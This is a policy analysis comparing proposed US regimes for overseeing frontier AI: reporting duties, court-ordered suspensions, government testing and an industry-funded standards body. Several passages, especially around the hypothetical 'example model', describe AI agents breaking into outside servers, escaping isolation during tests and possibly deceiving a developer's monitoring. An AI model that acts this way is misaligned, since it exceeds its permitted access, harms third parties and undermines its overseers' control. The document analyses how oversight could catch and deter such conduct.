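When training ends on March 1, the company can use the model to develop its successor without telling anyone. The framework covers internal use mainly through the risk report, and the next one is due on August 1. By then the model will have been writing code for five months and on sale for two. The system card, due at release on June 1, would probably be the first document that required the company to discuss the model publicly. It would include any effect of internal use on the company's risk assessment. An evaluator with access to the company's most capable models might learn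 of the model earlier if a review fell in the spring.

The company would probably not have to report the April break-in. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The example model entered another firm's server, but nobody took the model's weights and nobody was hurt.

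The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and does not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The example involves no deception, so the company would not have to report the break-in to the agency. If the model had disguised its activity to get past the company's monitoring, the break-in might have qualified, because the test was not designed to provoke deception.

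Probably none of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July would have been reportable under its own definition, because Claude used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting it that summer, because they got around their isolation, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so. Although Anthropic wrote the definition before any of these events became public, it leaves out unauthorised access to other people's computers, which is what the models did.

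The agency's ability to stop the release on June 1 depends mostly on the company's record. If the company's reports are up to date and a competent evaluator found the risk low in the last round, it can release the model without asking the agency's permission. If the last review found that its existing models posed a significant risk, the agency could seek a ban on further deployments, which would cover the example model. Anthropic does not specify whether such a ban would extend to use inside the company. It also does not tie the evaluator's review to the release date, although Amodei's essay suggests that a model would have to pass its tests before release.

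### Courts, evaluators and thresholds

A company can release a model in minutes, much faster than an agency can go to court, and if it publishes the weights, no judge can recall the copies. An ordinary lawsuit could easily outlast the example model's commercial life. Anthropic's proposal for provisional orders and fast-track lawsuits is a reasonable response, since American judges already issue emergency orders within days in other fields. Proving the case would be harder, because the agency would have to persuade a judge about future harm using technical evidence that mostly belongs to the company.

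Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows how the company might settle the questions that the framework leaves open. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the framework into legislative language but does not include everything the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

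Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also bar any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, which suggests that a judge could suspend all three.

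Hashim (2026) contends in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order. That omission may matter less than it seems, because the department would already have had to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous losses.

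The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. The framework required a significant risk, which an evaluator could find well before anyone was in immediate danger. A model that is making its successors steadily harder to control might never pose an imminent risk itself. Hashim credits the draft with provisions on automated research, but such research is not among the listed grounds for a suspension. Anthropic had its own reasons to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models two days after Amodei's essay appeared, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

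The shortage of evaluators is a more basic difficulty, because the framework can block a dangerous model only on the basis of their work or the company's own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for relying on measurement methods and assessors that do not yet exist. Anthropic's plan has the same weakness, and the company admits that there is not yet a mature field of independent evaluators. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn studying one question about the company. If five companies each published two risk reports a year, evaluators would have to write ten reviews, each covering four risks.

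Anthropic proposes starting with the companies' own assessments, requiring at least one outside evaluator after six months, and using public or pooled money to help the field grow. That order is sensible, but six months is very little time to find people who understand both frontier models and biological weapons and have no ties to the developers. Assigning evaluators at random also requires having several to choose from.

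The draft bill also drops much of the protection against lenient evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The rule on fees would not prevent this, because an evaluator known for leniency can win more clients even if no payment depends on a favourable finding.

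Compute thresholds become outdated as engineers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by half each year, then in a little over three years a company could match the example model with fewer than 10^25 operations, and the rules would not cover the new model. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It suggests eventually adding a capability threshold, and wants the agency to review the criteria at least once a year. A capability threshold would help only if lawmakers also relaxed the money test, because a small company with a dangerous model would otherwise remain exempt.

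The draft is also less adaptable than the framework. According to Hashim, it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress. Cimino has suggested that later proposals will address some of the criticisms, and Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite the wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei had warned in June that fixed requirements become outdated and that legislation is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

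## Compulsory government testing without a veto

Anthropic's plan would let a federal agency ask a court to stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would have the government test the most capable models before release but let their developers decide whether to release them. Its publication on June 2, 2026, coincided with Altman's visit to Washington. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked Congress to go further, but still did not ask for a government veto.

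### Why OpenAI wants a tester

OpenAI's first reason, given in the blueprint, is that elected governments should choose the pace of AI, rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Altman told leaders at the G7 summit in June, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

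Governments currently know too little to choose well. OpenAI thinks recursive self-improvement may be the most important safety problem of the coming decade, yet officials have no reliable way to measure progress toward it. Governments do have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that companies lack. A company can check whether its model answers questions about pathogens, but only the government can compare those answers with classified knowledge of biological weapons.

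OpenAI also argues that CAISI must build up its expertise and credibility before it takes on much responsibility, then gain new duties as it gets the staff and money to carry them out. This is a good argument for delaying a veto, since an inexperienced agency could easily block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, but a weaker argument for never having one. The blueprint calls for CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities, but says its role is "not to approve or block deployments" and gives no conditions under which that might change.

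A predictable review can help a company release a model on time, but an improvised one can become "an unpredictable bottleneck", according to OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, likes the choice of CAISI because he thinks a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified work is less likely to turn testing into licensing. He worries that the June order's classified process could do that. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz quotes Ball and agrees that CAISI should do the work, not the National Security Agency.

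### From funding to compulsory tests

Congress would begin by making CAISI permanent and funding it. The director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive salaries, and engineers from industry could join it temporarily. Other agencies would supply staff and data on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. CAISI would also need computers cleared for classified work.

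Once CAISI was ready, the law would require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. Evaluators would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. They could recommend changes, but the company would decide whether to make them. It would then have to publish the findings and its response.

The law would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when an updated model needs another test, so that companies can keep releasing small improvements.

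OpenAI accepts that tests at release may not show how capabilities develop between releases. The blueprint would therefore have outside organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess companies above a certain capability threshold. The assessors would look first at progress toward recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, and security and monitoring. They would give their findings to CAISI, and the blueprint does not require anyone to publish them.

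CAISI would first have to write the assessment standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it also supports Appia, a project to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply.

A separate annual audit would check whether each company followed its own safety framework. The blueprint also calls for whistleblower protections, secure model weights and penalties for breaking the rules. It opposes any blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harms.

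Much of this already exists in state law, and OpenAI wants Congress to build on it. Under what the company calls *reverse federalism*, states pass similar laws that together work as a national standard, and Congress later adopts that standard and displaces state laws on the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) identified three elements that state laws should have in common: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He did not want states to run highly technical tests, because they lack the federal government's experts and classified systems.

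The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress could displace the state laws with a single statute, while the test methods and a supply of qualified assessors will take years to develop. Until the federal system works, companies could face less oversight than they do now.

### What changed by September

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on September 9 to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He promised that OpenAI would support serious proposals even if it would have written them differently. In the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Shah (2026) connected the request to the recent cases of AI agents entering outside systems during tests.

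The most specific change concerned those cases. In June, OpenAI had asked for reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved an unreleased model.

Under the September statement, a company whose model got past another organisation's security during development or evaluation would have to promptly notify that organisation in writing. The duty would apply if the model materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Unlike Anthropic's proposal, this duty would probably have covered the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

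This notice would go to the victim, not to CAISI or the public. OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but had not yet decided which ones. Reuters had just reported another incident that OpenAI knew about and had not disclosed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Lehane also wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for *misalignment*, which here means pursuing a goal in ways that violate people's intentions or established limits. The duty to notify victims depends on this monitoring.

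The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* gives OpenAI's list little credit because well-resourced frontier companies already do everything on it. The duty to notify victims looks like an exception, if Reuters is right. Making these practices compulsory also has some value, because a company can drop a voluntary practice when a competitor gets ahead.

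The June blueprint had called for governments to have enough information to make decisions about the pace of development. In the statement, Lehane also went further on this point, calling for governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He said that safety should come first if a company could not meet them without slowing down, but did not say where the bars should be.

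Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These proposals go well beyond testing at release. OpenAI's September statement did not ask for a government veto, but the company could still accept a veto because Lehane promised to support imperfect bills.

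### An atomic agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority before they wanted a stronger CAISI. In 2023, they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Altman used almost the same words at a summit in India that year, adding that the body should be able to respond rapidly.

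The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Its inspectors also check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot force a country to comply, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council.

Altman published his most detailed version in the Financial Times in July, and the newspaper Al Bayan ran it in Arabic as *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (2026). He proposed an international forum of government representatives and independent technical experts, led by the United States. It would set safety standards and publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. Countries would become members by following its rules, and companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification. In return, they would get reliable access to advanced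 AI.

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the English text, in which Altman hoped the forum would also "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". He warned that without common standards, tight restrictions might become the only option, perhaps with each country imposing its own. He also cited aviation and finance as areas where countries already follow international rules, and noted that the IAEA began during the Cold War.

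Unlike CAISI, the forum could penalize those who broke the rules by denying them access. This would work best on countries that depend on American models and much less well on China, which has capable models of its own, some of which anyone can download. In May, Lehane said that OpenAI would support a body that included China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In his July article, Altman suggested starting with the countries at the G7 summit.

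Altman also does not explain how the forum would restrain the developers themselves, who already have access to their own models. SiliconANGLE adds that inspectors can examine a nuclear plant much more easily than a training run inside a data centre.

In their reply, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall and a co-author say a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise. But they want a global agency, because they think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

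OpenAI returned to the subject in September with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposed a way to coordinate national and international standards, along with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) noted that the standards would cover recursive self-improvement. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that the US government was by then exploring an AI hotline with China. Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

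### The example model

Suppose Congress has enacted the June blueprint, CAISI has 30 days to evaluate a model, and the example model is capable enough to need a test. Its maker can start using it internally on March 1 without telling CAISI, because only a public release requires an evaluation. An outside assessor might find out before CAISI does. The blueprint does not specify how often assessors would visit, but if they came every six months, the chance of a visit during the 92 days before release would be about even.

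The annual audit might not help much either, because it tests whether a company follows its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, applies to models the company has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. If the example company had a similar framework, its auditor might have little to report about a model used internally all spring to write code for its successor.

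The company would probably not have to report the April break-in under the June text, because the model had not yet been released to the public. A regulator could argue that internal use counts as deployment, since the blueprint refers to "internal deployments". But the break-in happened during a test, and the blueprint does not define a critical safety incident.

On May 2, the company gives the model to CAISI. Three weeks later, CAISI finds that users can easily get past the safeguards against cyberattacks and recommends a delay. The company disagrees and releases the model on June 1. It must publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but the blueprint sets no deadline. If CAISI had been too busy to finish by June 1, the company could have released the model with no findings to publish.

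The September version would mainly change what happens in April. The company would have to be monitoring the model. If it discovered the break-in and the access was material, it would have to notify the other firm promptly in writing, but the government might still not hear about it.

The shared rules on slowing down could also apply to the successor, but until governments write them, nobody can say whether they would stop it. The June 1 release would go ahead as before.

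### What a test achieves if nobody has to obey it

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that OpenAI's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. A company that ignores a warning risks its reputation at first and perhaps a lawsuit later. The institute thinks this is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one.

Even without a veto, a compulsory test would give information to people who have the power to act. Mowshowitz expects that if a result were alarming enough, the White House and the national security agencies would intervene with or without specific authority, and the major companies would understand what was expected of them and comply. The government had no testing law when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. With a test, such decisions would rest on better evidence, but they would be just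 as improvised, whereas OpenAI says it wants to give companies a predictable process.

Publishing the results could also make a company more cautious. If CAISI warned that a model's safeguards were weak and someone then used the model in an attack, the victims could show that the company knew about the danger. It is unclear whether they could win. The institute notes that the blueprint reduces liability to a single principle and does not specify what standard of care companies must meet or who could sue.

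Government business could also put pressure on companies. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This rule would penalise companies that skip the evaluation, but not those whose models do badly in it.

Advisory bodies can be effective. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot order changes, but most of its recommendations lead to them. However, its advice on aviation usually goes to the FAA, which can make airlines comply. CAISI would be advising the company that wants to release the model, and no regulator could make that company follow the advice.

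OpenAI's deadline weakens the test further. The institute objects that the rule would bind companies least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This modest change would prevent the worst outcome, in which a dangerous model reaches the public because the testers were short of staff. The blueprint also does not specify whether the countdown would pause if a company was slow to provide access. A bipartisan House draft from June implied funding of about $100 million a year, but the institute expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more.

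The quality of the advice would depend on who designed the tests. CAISI would write the measurements for recursive self-improvement, but with the developers' help and data. The institute considers this the most lasting source of industry influence in the plan, because whoever defines the measurements decides what counts as dangerous. It also doubts that the country needs a new market of private assessors for about five companies, and thinks government staff could do the work faster and more independently.

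OpenAI's plan would let CAISI form its own view of a model but not act on it. The agency Anthropic suggests could go to court, but it could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. A law that let CAISI go to court based on its own judgement would be stronger than either plan.

The test in OpenAI's plan would probably be most useful when the problems it finds are either very serious or minor. Few companies would release a model that government scientists had said could help kill thousands of people, and a company might willingly fix minor problems. The test would be less useful if a finding were serious but disputed and a competitor were about to release its own model. The company would then have a strong incentive to side with its own experts, and under OpenAI's plan it could still release the model.

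## A standards body paid for by the industry

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a test that AI companies would eventually have to pass before selling a frontier model in the United States. A private organisation would run the test, and the companies would supply most of the money. Hassabis stepped down in August to become chairman of the lab and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

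In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that companies are improving AI faster than anyone can understand it, and that commercial and geopolitical competition leaves too little time for understanding to catch up. He told Axios that within 18 months, openly downloadable models could have the hacking skills AI has today and pose far worse biological and nuclear threats, beyond any government's control.

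### How the body would work

The United States would establish the body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority, and that he was thinking of winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He does not say who would appoint them. The field is small, so many of the best candidates have probably worked for or advised one of the companies.

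A model would count as a frontier model if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Benchmarks would cover a small company with a very capable model, which the financial test in Anthropic's framework would miss. But a company could tune a model to score just below the thresholds. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. That seems plausible while the testing is voluntary, but less plausible once a failed test can block a sale.

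The body would then test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and other high-risk fields. It would check whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards, and whether a model reasons in text that people can read. Federal agencies and the government's national laboratories, some of which design American nuclear weapons, would help with national security tests.

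Hassabis wants the body to revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. It would begin by consulting the companies on the tests. Later it would write its own and keep the questions secret, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. The body would also encourage companies to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, defend themselves against hackers and spend enough on safety research.

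### Why the industry liked it

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the plan thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI* that even David Sacks, a longtime opponent of licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Information wrote at the time, however, that such compliments would do little to advance the idea.

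An industry-funded standards body is appealing partly because it could match the salaries AI companies pay the few people who can test frontier models, and could buy the computing power that large tests need. It also would not depend on Congress for its annual budget.

An industry-funded body could also move faster than a federal agency. To make a new rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them, which can take a year or more. A private body could replace an outdated benchmark in weeks. The advantage is smaller for binding rules, since a federal supervisor would have to review them.

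A standards body more independent of the government might find it easier to keep a director than CAISI, the obvious government alternative. CAISI was in some disorder that July. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Kahn considers the proposal politically astute. The Trump administration had repeatedly refused to set up a licensing system, but Axios reported that officials privately admitted they could not leave the companies entirely alone. Hassabis proposed a regulator that would not quite be part of the government, would start out voluntary and would cost taxpayers very little.

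### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model for the standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Its more than 3,200 member firms fund it through fees. Its board must have more governors from outside the industry than from within it.

FINRA writes rules for its members, but most take effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the markets, approves them after public comment. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and practices. If they find violations, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

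Expulsion is a serious penalty, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938, but did not generally require brokers to join one until 1983. Joseph Hoefer, a principal at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, recounts the legal history in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026). In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge to its powers. Hoefer concludes that a private regulator is legally secure only if the government genuinely reviews its decisions.

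### What the AI version leaves out

Hassabis keeps FINRA's industry funding, its mixed board and its general structure of private experts under federal oversight, but he leaves out most of what lets FINRA enforce its rules. His essay names no federal supervisor, gives the body no power to inspect companies' records or fine them, and provides no way to appeal.

Congress has also passed no law for frontier AI comparable to the main securities statutes, which were in place before it authorised brokers to regulate themselves. FINRA's predecessor therefore had public rules to build on, while an AI body would have no law to enforce. Congress would also have to choose a supervisor. Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body is too strong, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for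 futures trading. Neither agency's authority extends to AI models.

The two bodies would also do different work. FINRA's examiners check how brokers treat their customers, but do not certify that a share is a good investment. Hassabis's body would judge the product itself, and the methods for doing that are much less settled than the rules for keeping a customer's money separate from the firm's.

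A standards body with few members would also depend more on each one's funding. If five AI companies paid equal shares, any one of them could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. Few of FINRA's members could cut its budget by a similar share, and the law does not let them leave and stay in business.

### From a voluntary test to a compulsory one

In the first phase, companies would voluntarily share their models with the body "up to 30 days before release". Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could take part while giving testers only a week. The proposal would not require anyone to publish the test results or delay a release because of them. Companies would also work with the body on critical flaws found after release.

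In the second phase, a frontier model would have to pass before a company could deploy it in the United States. This is effectively a licence, and it would give the body more power over releases than either Anthropic's framework or OpenAI's blueprint gives a government agency.

Sacks's support is surprising because Hassabis openly plans for voluntary vetting to become mandatory. In May, Sacks had feared that this would happen or that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Perhaps Sacks was endorsing only the voluntary phase, or minded a licence less if a private body issued it.

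Hassabis says the change "could quickly follow" once the tests have proved "effective and robust". He does not say who would decide this, or by when. The companies would help write the early tests, and a company that did not want compulsory rules could argue for years that the tests were not ready. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the non-profit LawZero, said in Kahn's newsletter in July that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the body's standards.

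A useful roadmap would need dates, and probably a law making the tests compulsory on a set day unless Congress postponed it. Membership of the brokers' body was voluntary for 45 years, which shows how long the first phase can last without such a law. From the 1960s, the SEC directly regulated brokers who had not joined, but an AI company that stayed out of Hassabis's body would face no equivalent regulation.

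The compulsory phase would cover foreign and open-source models as well as American ones. Kahn thinks it could become a global standard in practice, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about drugs. It would do little to restrict a model that a foreign army built for its own use. Open-source models would also be hard to regulate, because a developer with no American business could post one abroad and Americans could still download it.

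Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". He does not say who would make that decision, what would justify it or whether a company could refuse. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. American courts have protected some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it closely. An AI body would probably need similar protection from Congress before its members would risk slowing down together.

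### The example model

The example model's benchmark scores would decide whether it counted as a frontier model, regardless of its training compute or its maker's revenue. If it qualified, its maker could still start using it internally on March 1 during the voluntary phase without telling anyone. The plan doesn't require companies to report incidents, so the maker could also keep the April break-in secret.

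The company could submit the model on May 2 at the earliest. The testers, who have not heard what happened in April, give it a task in an isolated environment and watch it try to get out. They report this to the company, which decides that the problem is minor and releases the model on June 1. The company could also have skipped the test and given up the prestige.

In the compulsory phase, the same result could stop the American release. The model fails on May 20, and the company spends the summer fixing it. Hassabis's rule concerns deployment "in the US market", which suggests that the company could sell the model abroad in the meantime. It could probably also keep using the model internally to write code for its successor. If the model passed on September 1, it would have been doing that work for six months, including more than three months after failing a safety test.

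The slowdown is the strongest measure in Hassabis's plan and the only one that might restrict this internal work. It would require a decision covering several companies, so it is poorly suited to a danger that comes from one model inside one company.

### FINRA's record

Critics of FINRA say it goes easy on the firms that pay for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to follow the rules.

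FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which warns investors away from them, but labeled no firms in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG used public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

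SLCG's clients have an interest in finding misconduct, and FINRA may have known things about the 13 firms that were not in public records. FINRA's rule also lets a firm avoid the label by dismissing risky brokers. Even so, it would be odd if all 13 had a good reason to escape it. The finding shows that a regulator can acquire a new power and then not use it, although it does not prove that industry money caused the leniency. The risk of such inaction is a serious concern for a standards body whose second phase depends on failing its funders' products.

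Government regulators can be lenient too, as the FAA was with Boeing. The AI body would be more prone to leniency than FINRA is, because it would have a handful of rich members instead of thousands. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but does not think they can replace public oversight.

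### Taking the industry's money without its influence

Nine days after the essay appeared, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, in which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy advise on how to design such a body. Two of the three had been senior AI officials, at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think FINRA is a reasonable starting point but worry about the funding. They compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

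Their remedy is to divide the work among separate institutions. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Organisations with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, could work with a civil rights group. This would remove the companies' most direct influence over the standards, but the plan would lose some of its political appeal because someone else would have to pay for part of it.

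Nguyen and colleagues would also have companies commit to funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. Evaluators could then examine the example model in March instead of May. They still could not stop the company from using it, but they would know that it existed.

The paper questions whether a single pass before release means much, because models change and the science of testing them is immature. It proposes certifying a company's processes and its continuing monitoring, and saying openly that early results are provisional. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's second phase, in which one result decides whether a company can sell its model. A body that followed the paper's advice might need to judge the company's whole safety programme, as an auditor would.

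Classified findings pose another problem that FINRA has never had. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group of intelligence staff with security clearances who would help improve the tests without writing them. Under their proposal, the public would see ratings, the company would see confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous details. Nguyen and colleagues also want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and rules to stop evaluators from treating the job as a step toward one at an AI company.

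Hoefer would rely more on Congress. He wants it to name a federal supervisor, perhaps the Commerce Department, that could approve, reject or rewrite the body's binding rules. Any compulsory system would expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it, partly to keep it from becoming a cartel for the largest companies.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to federal supervision itself. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he writes that the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The SEC would therefore offer an AI body little protection from a president who wanted to help one company or punish another.

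Gadinis prefers the way accountants set international standards. The profession itself ran the first standards committee, founded in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. For AI, a similar board would write the standards, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them.

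This is a good way to fund a standards body, since it keeps industry money at a distance from the people who write the rules. But the accountants took 28 years to adopt it, under pressure from a strong government agency. An accounting board also doesn't decide whether a company may sell its products, so copying it would mean giving up the requirement that companies pass before they can sell.

### The Treasury's version

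The administration was already working on something similar when Hassabis published his essay. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become more involved in AI policy earlier in the year, after banks warned that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve systems they use to send one another money.

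Three days after the essay, Bloomberg described a plan that Bessent had helped develop (Claims Journal, 2026). An independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and banks and AI companies would set safety standards together. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources could not say which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

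The SEC was an awkward choice. It regulates securities, and OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held, although both were considering going public. Going public would give the SEC authority over what a company tells investors, but not over whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

Officials then drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the most advanced models and circulated it within the administration. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's (2026) *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*. Gadinis wrote in mid-September that the Treasury's regulator would report to a Treasury official, not to the SEC, so the design may also have changed. An order could have set up the voluntary phase, but a compulsory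 pass would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress.

On September 29, Trump and the companies instead signed the Accord, which provides for internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Hassabis had hoped to have his standards body running by the end of the year, but in early December there was still no public sign of the executive order that might have created it.

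## Voluntary commitments and confidential government review

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments over a regulator, and its policy rests on two documents. The June order invites companies to show the government their most capable models, in confidence, before anyone else outside the company gets access. In the Accord, six companies agreed to supervise their own models and bring in outside auditors. Neither document gives any agency new power to stop a release.

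### The case for promises

Trump doubts that outsiders can do much inspecting. After the Accord was signed, he told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A government inspector starts without the weights, the records of the training run or the people who built the model, all of which the company has.

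He also worries about China. In May he called off the signing of an earlier version of the June order because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). Officials had been considering a 90-day government review, according to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings. If Chinese developers are only months behind, a 90-day wait before every release could use up much of the American lead.

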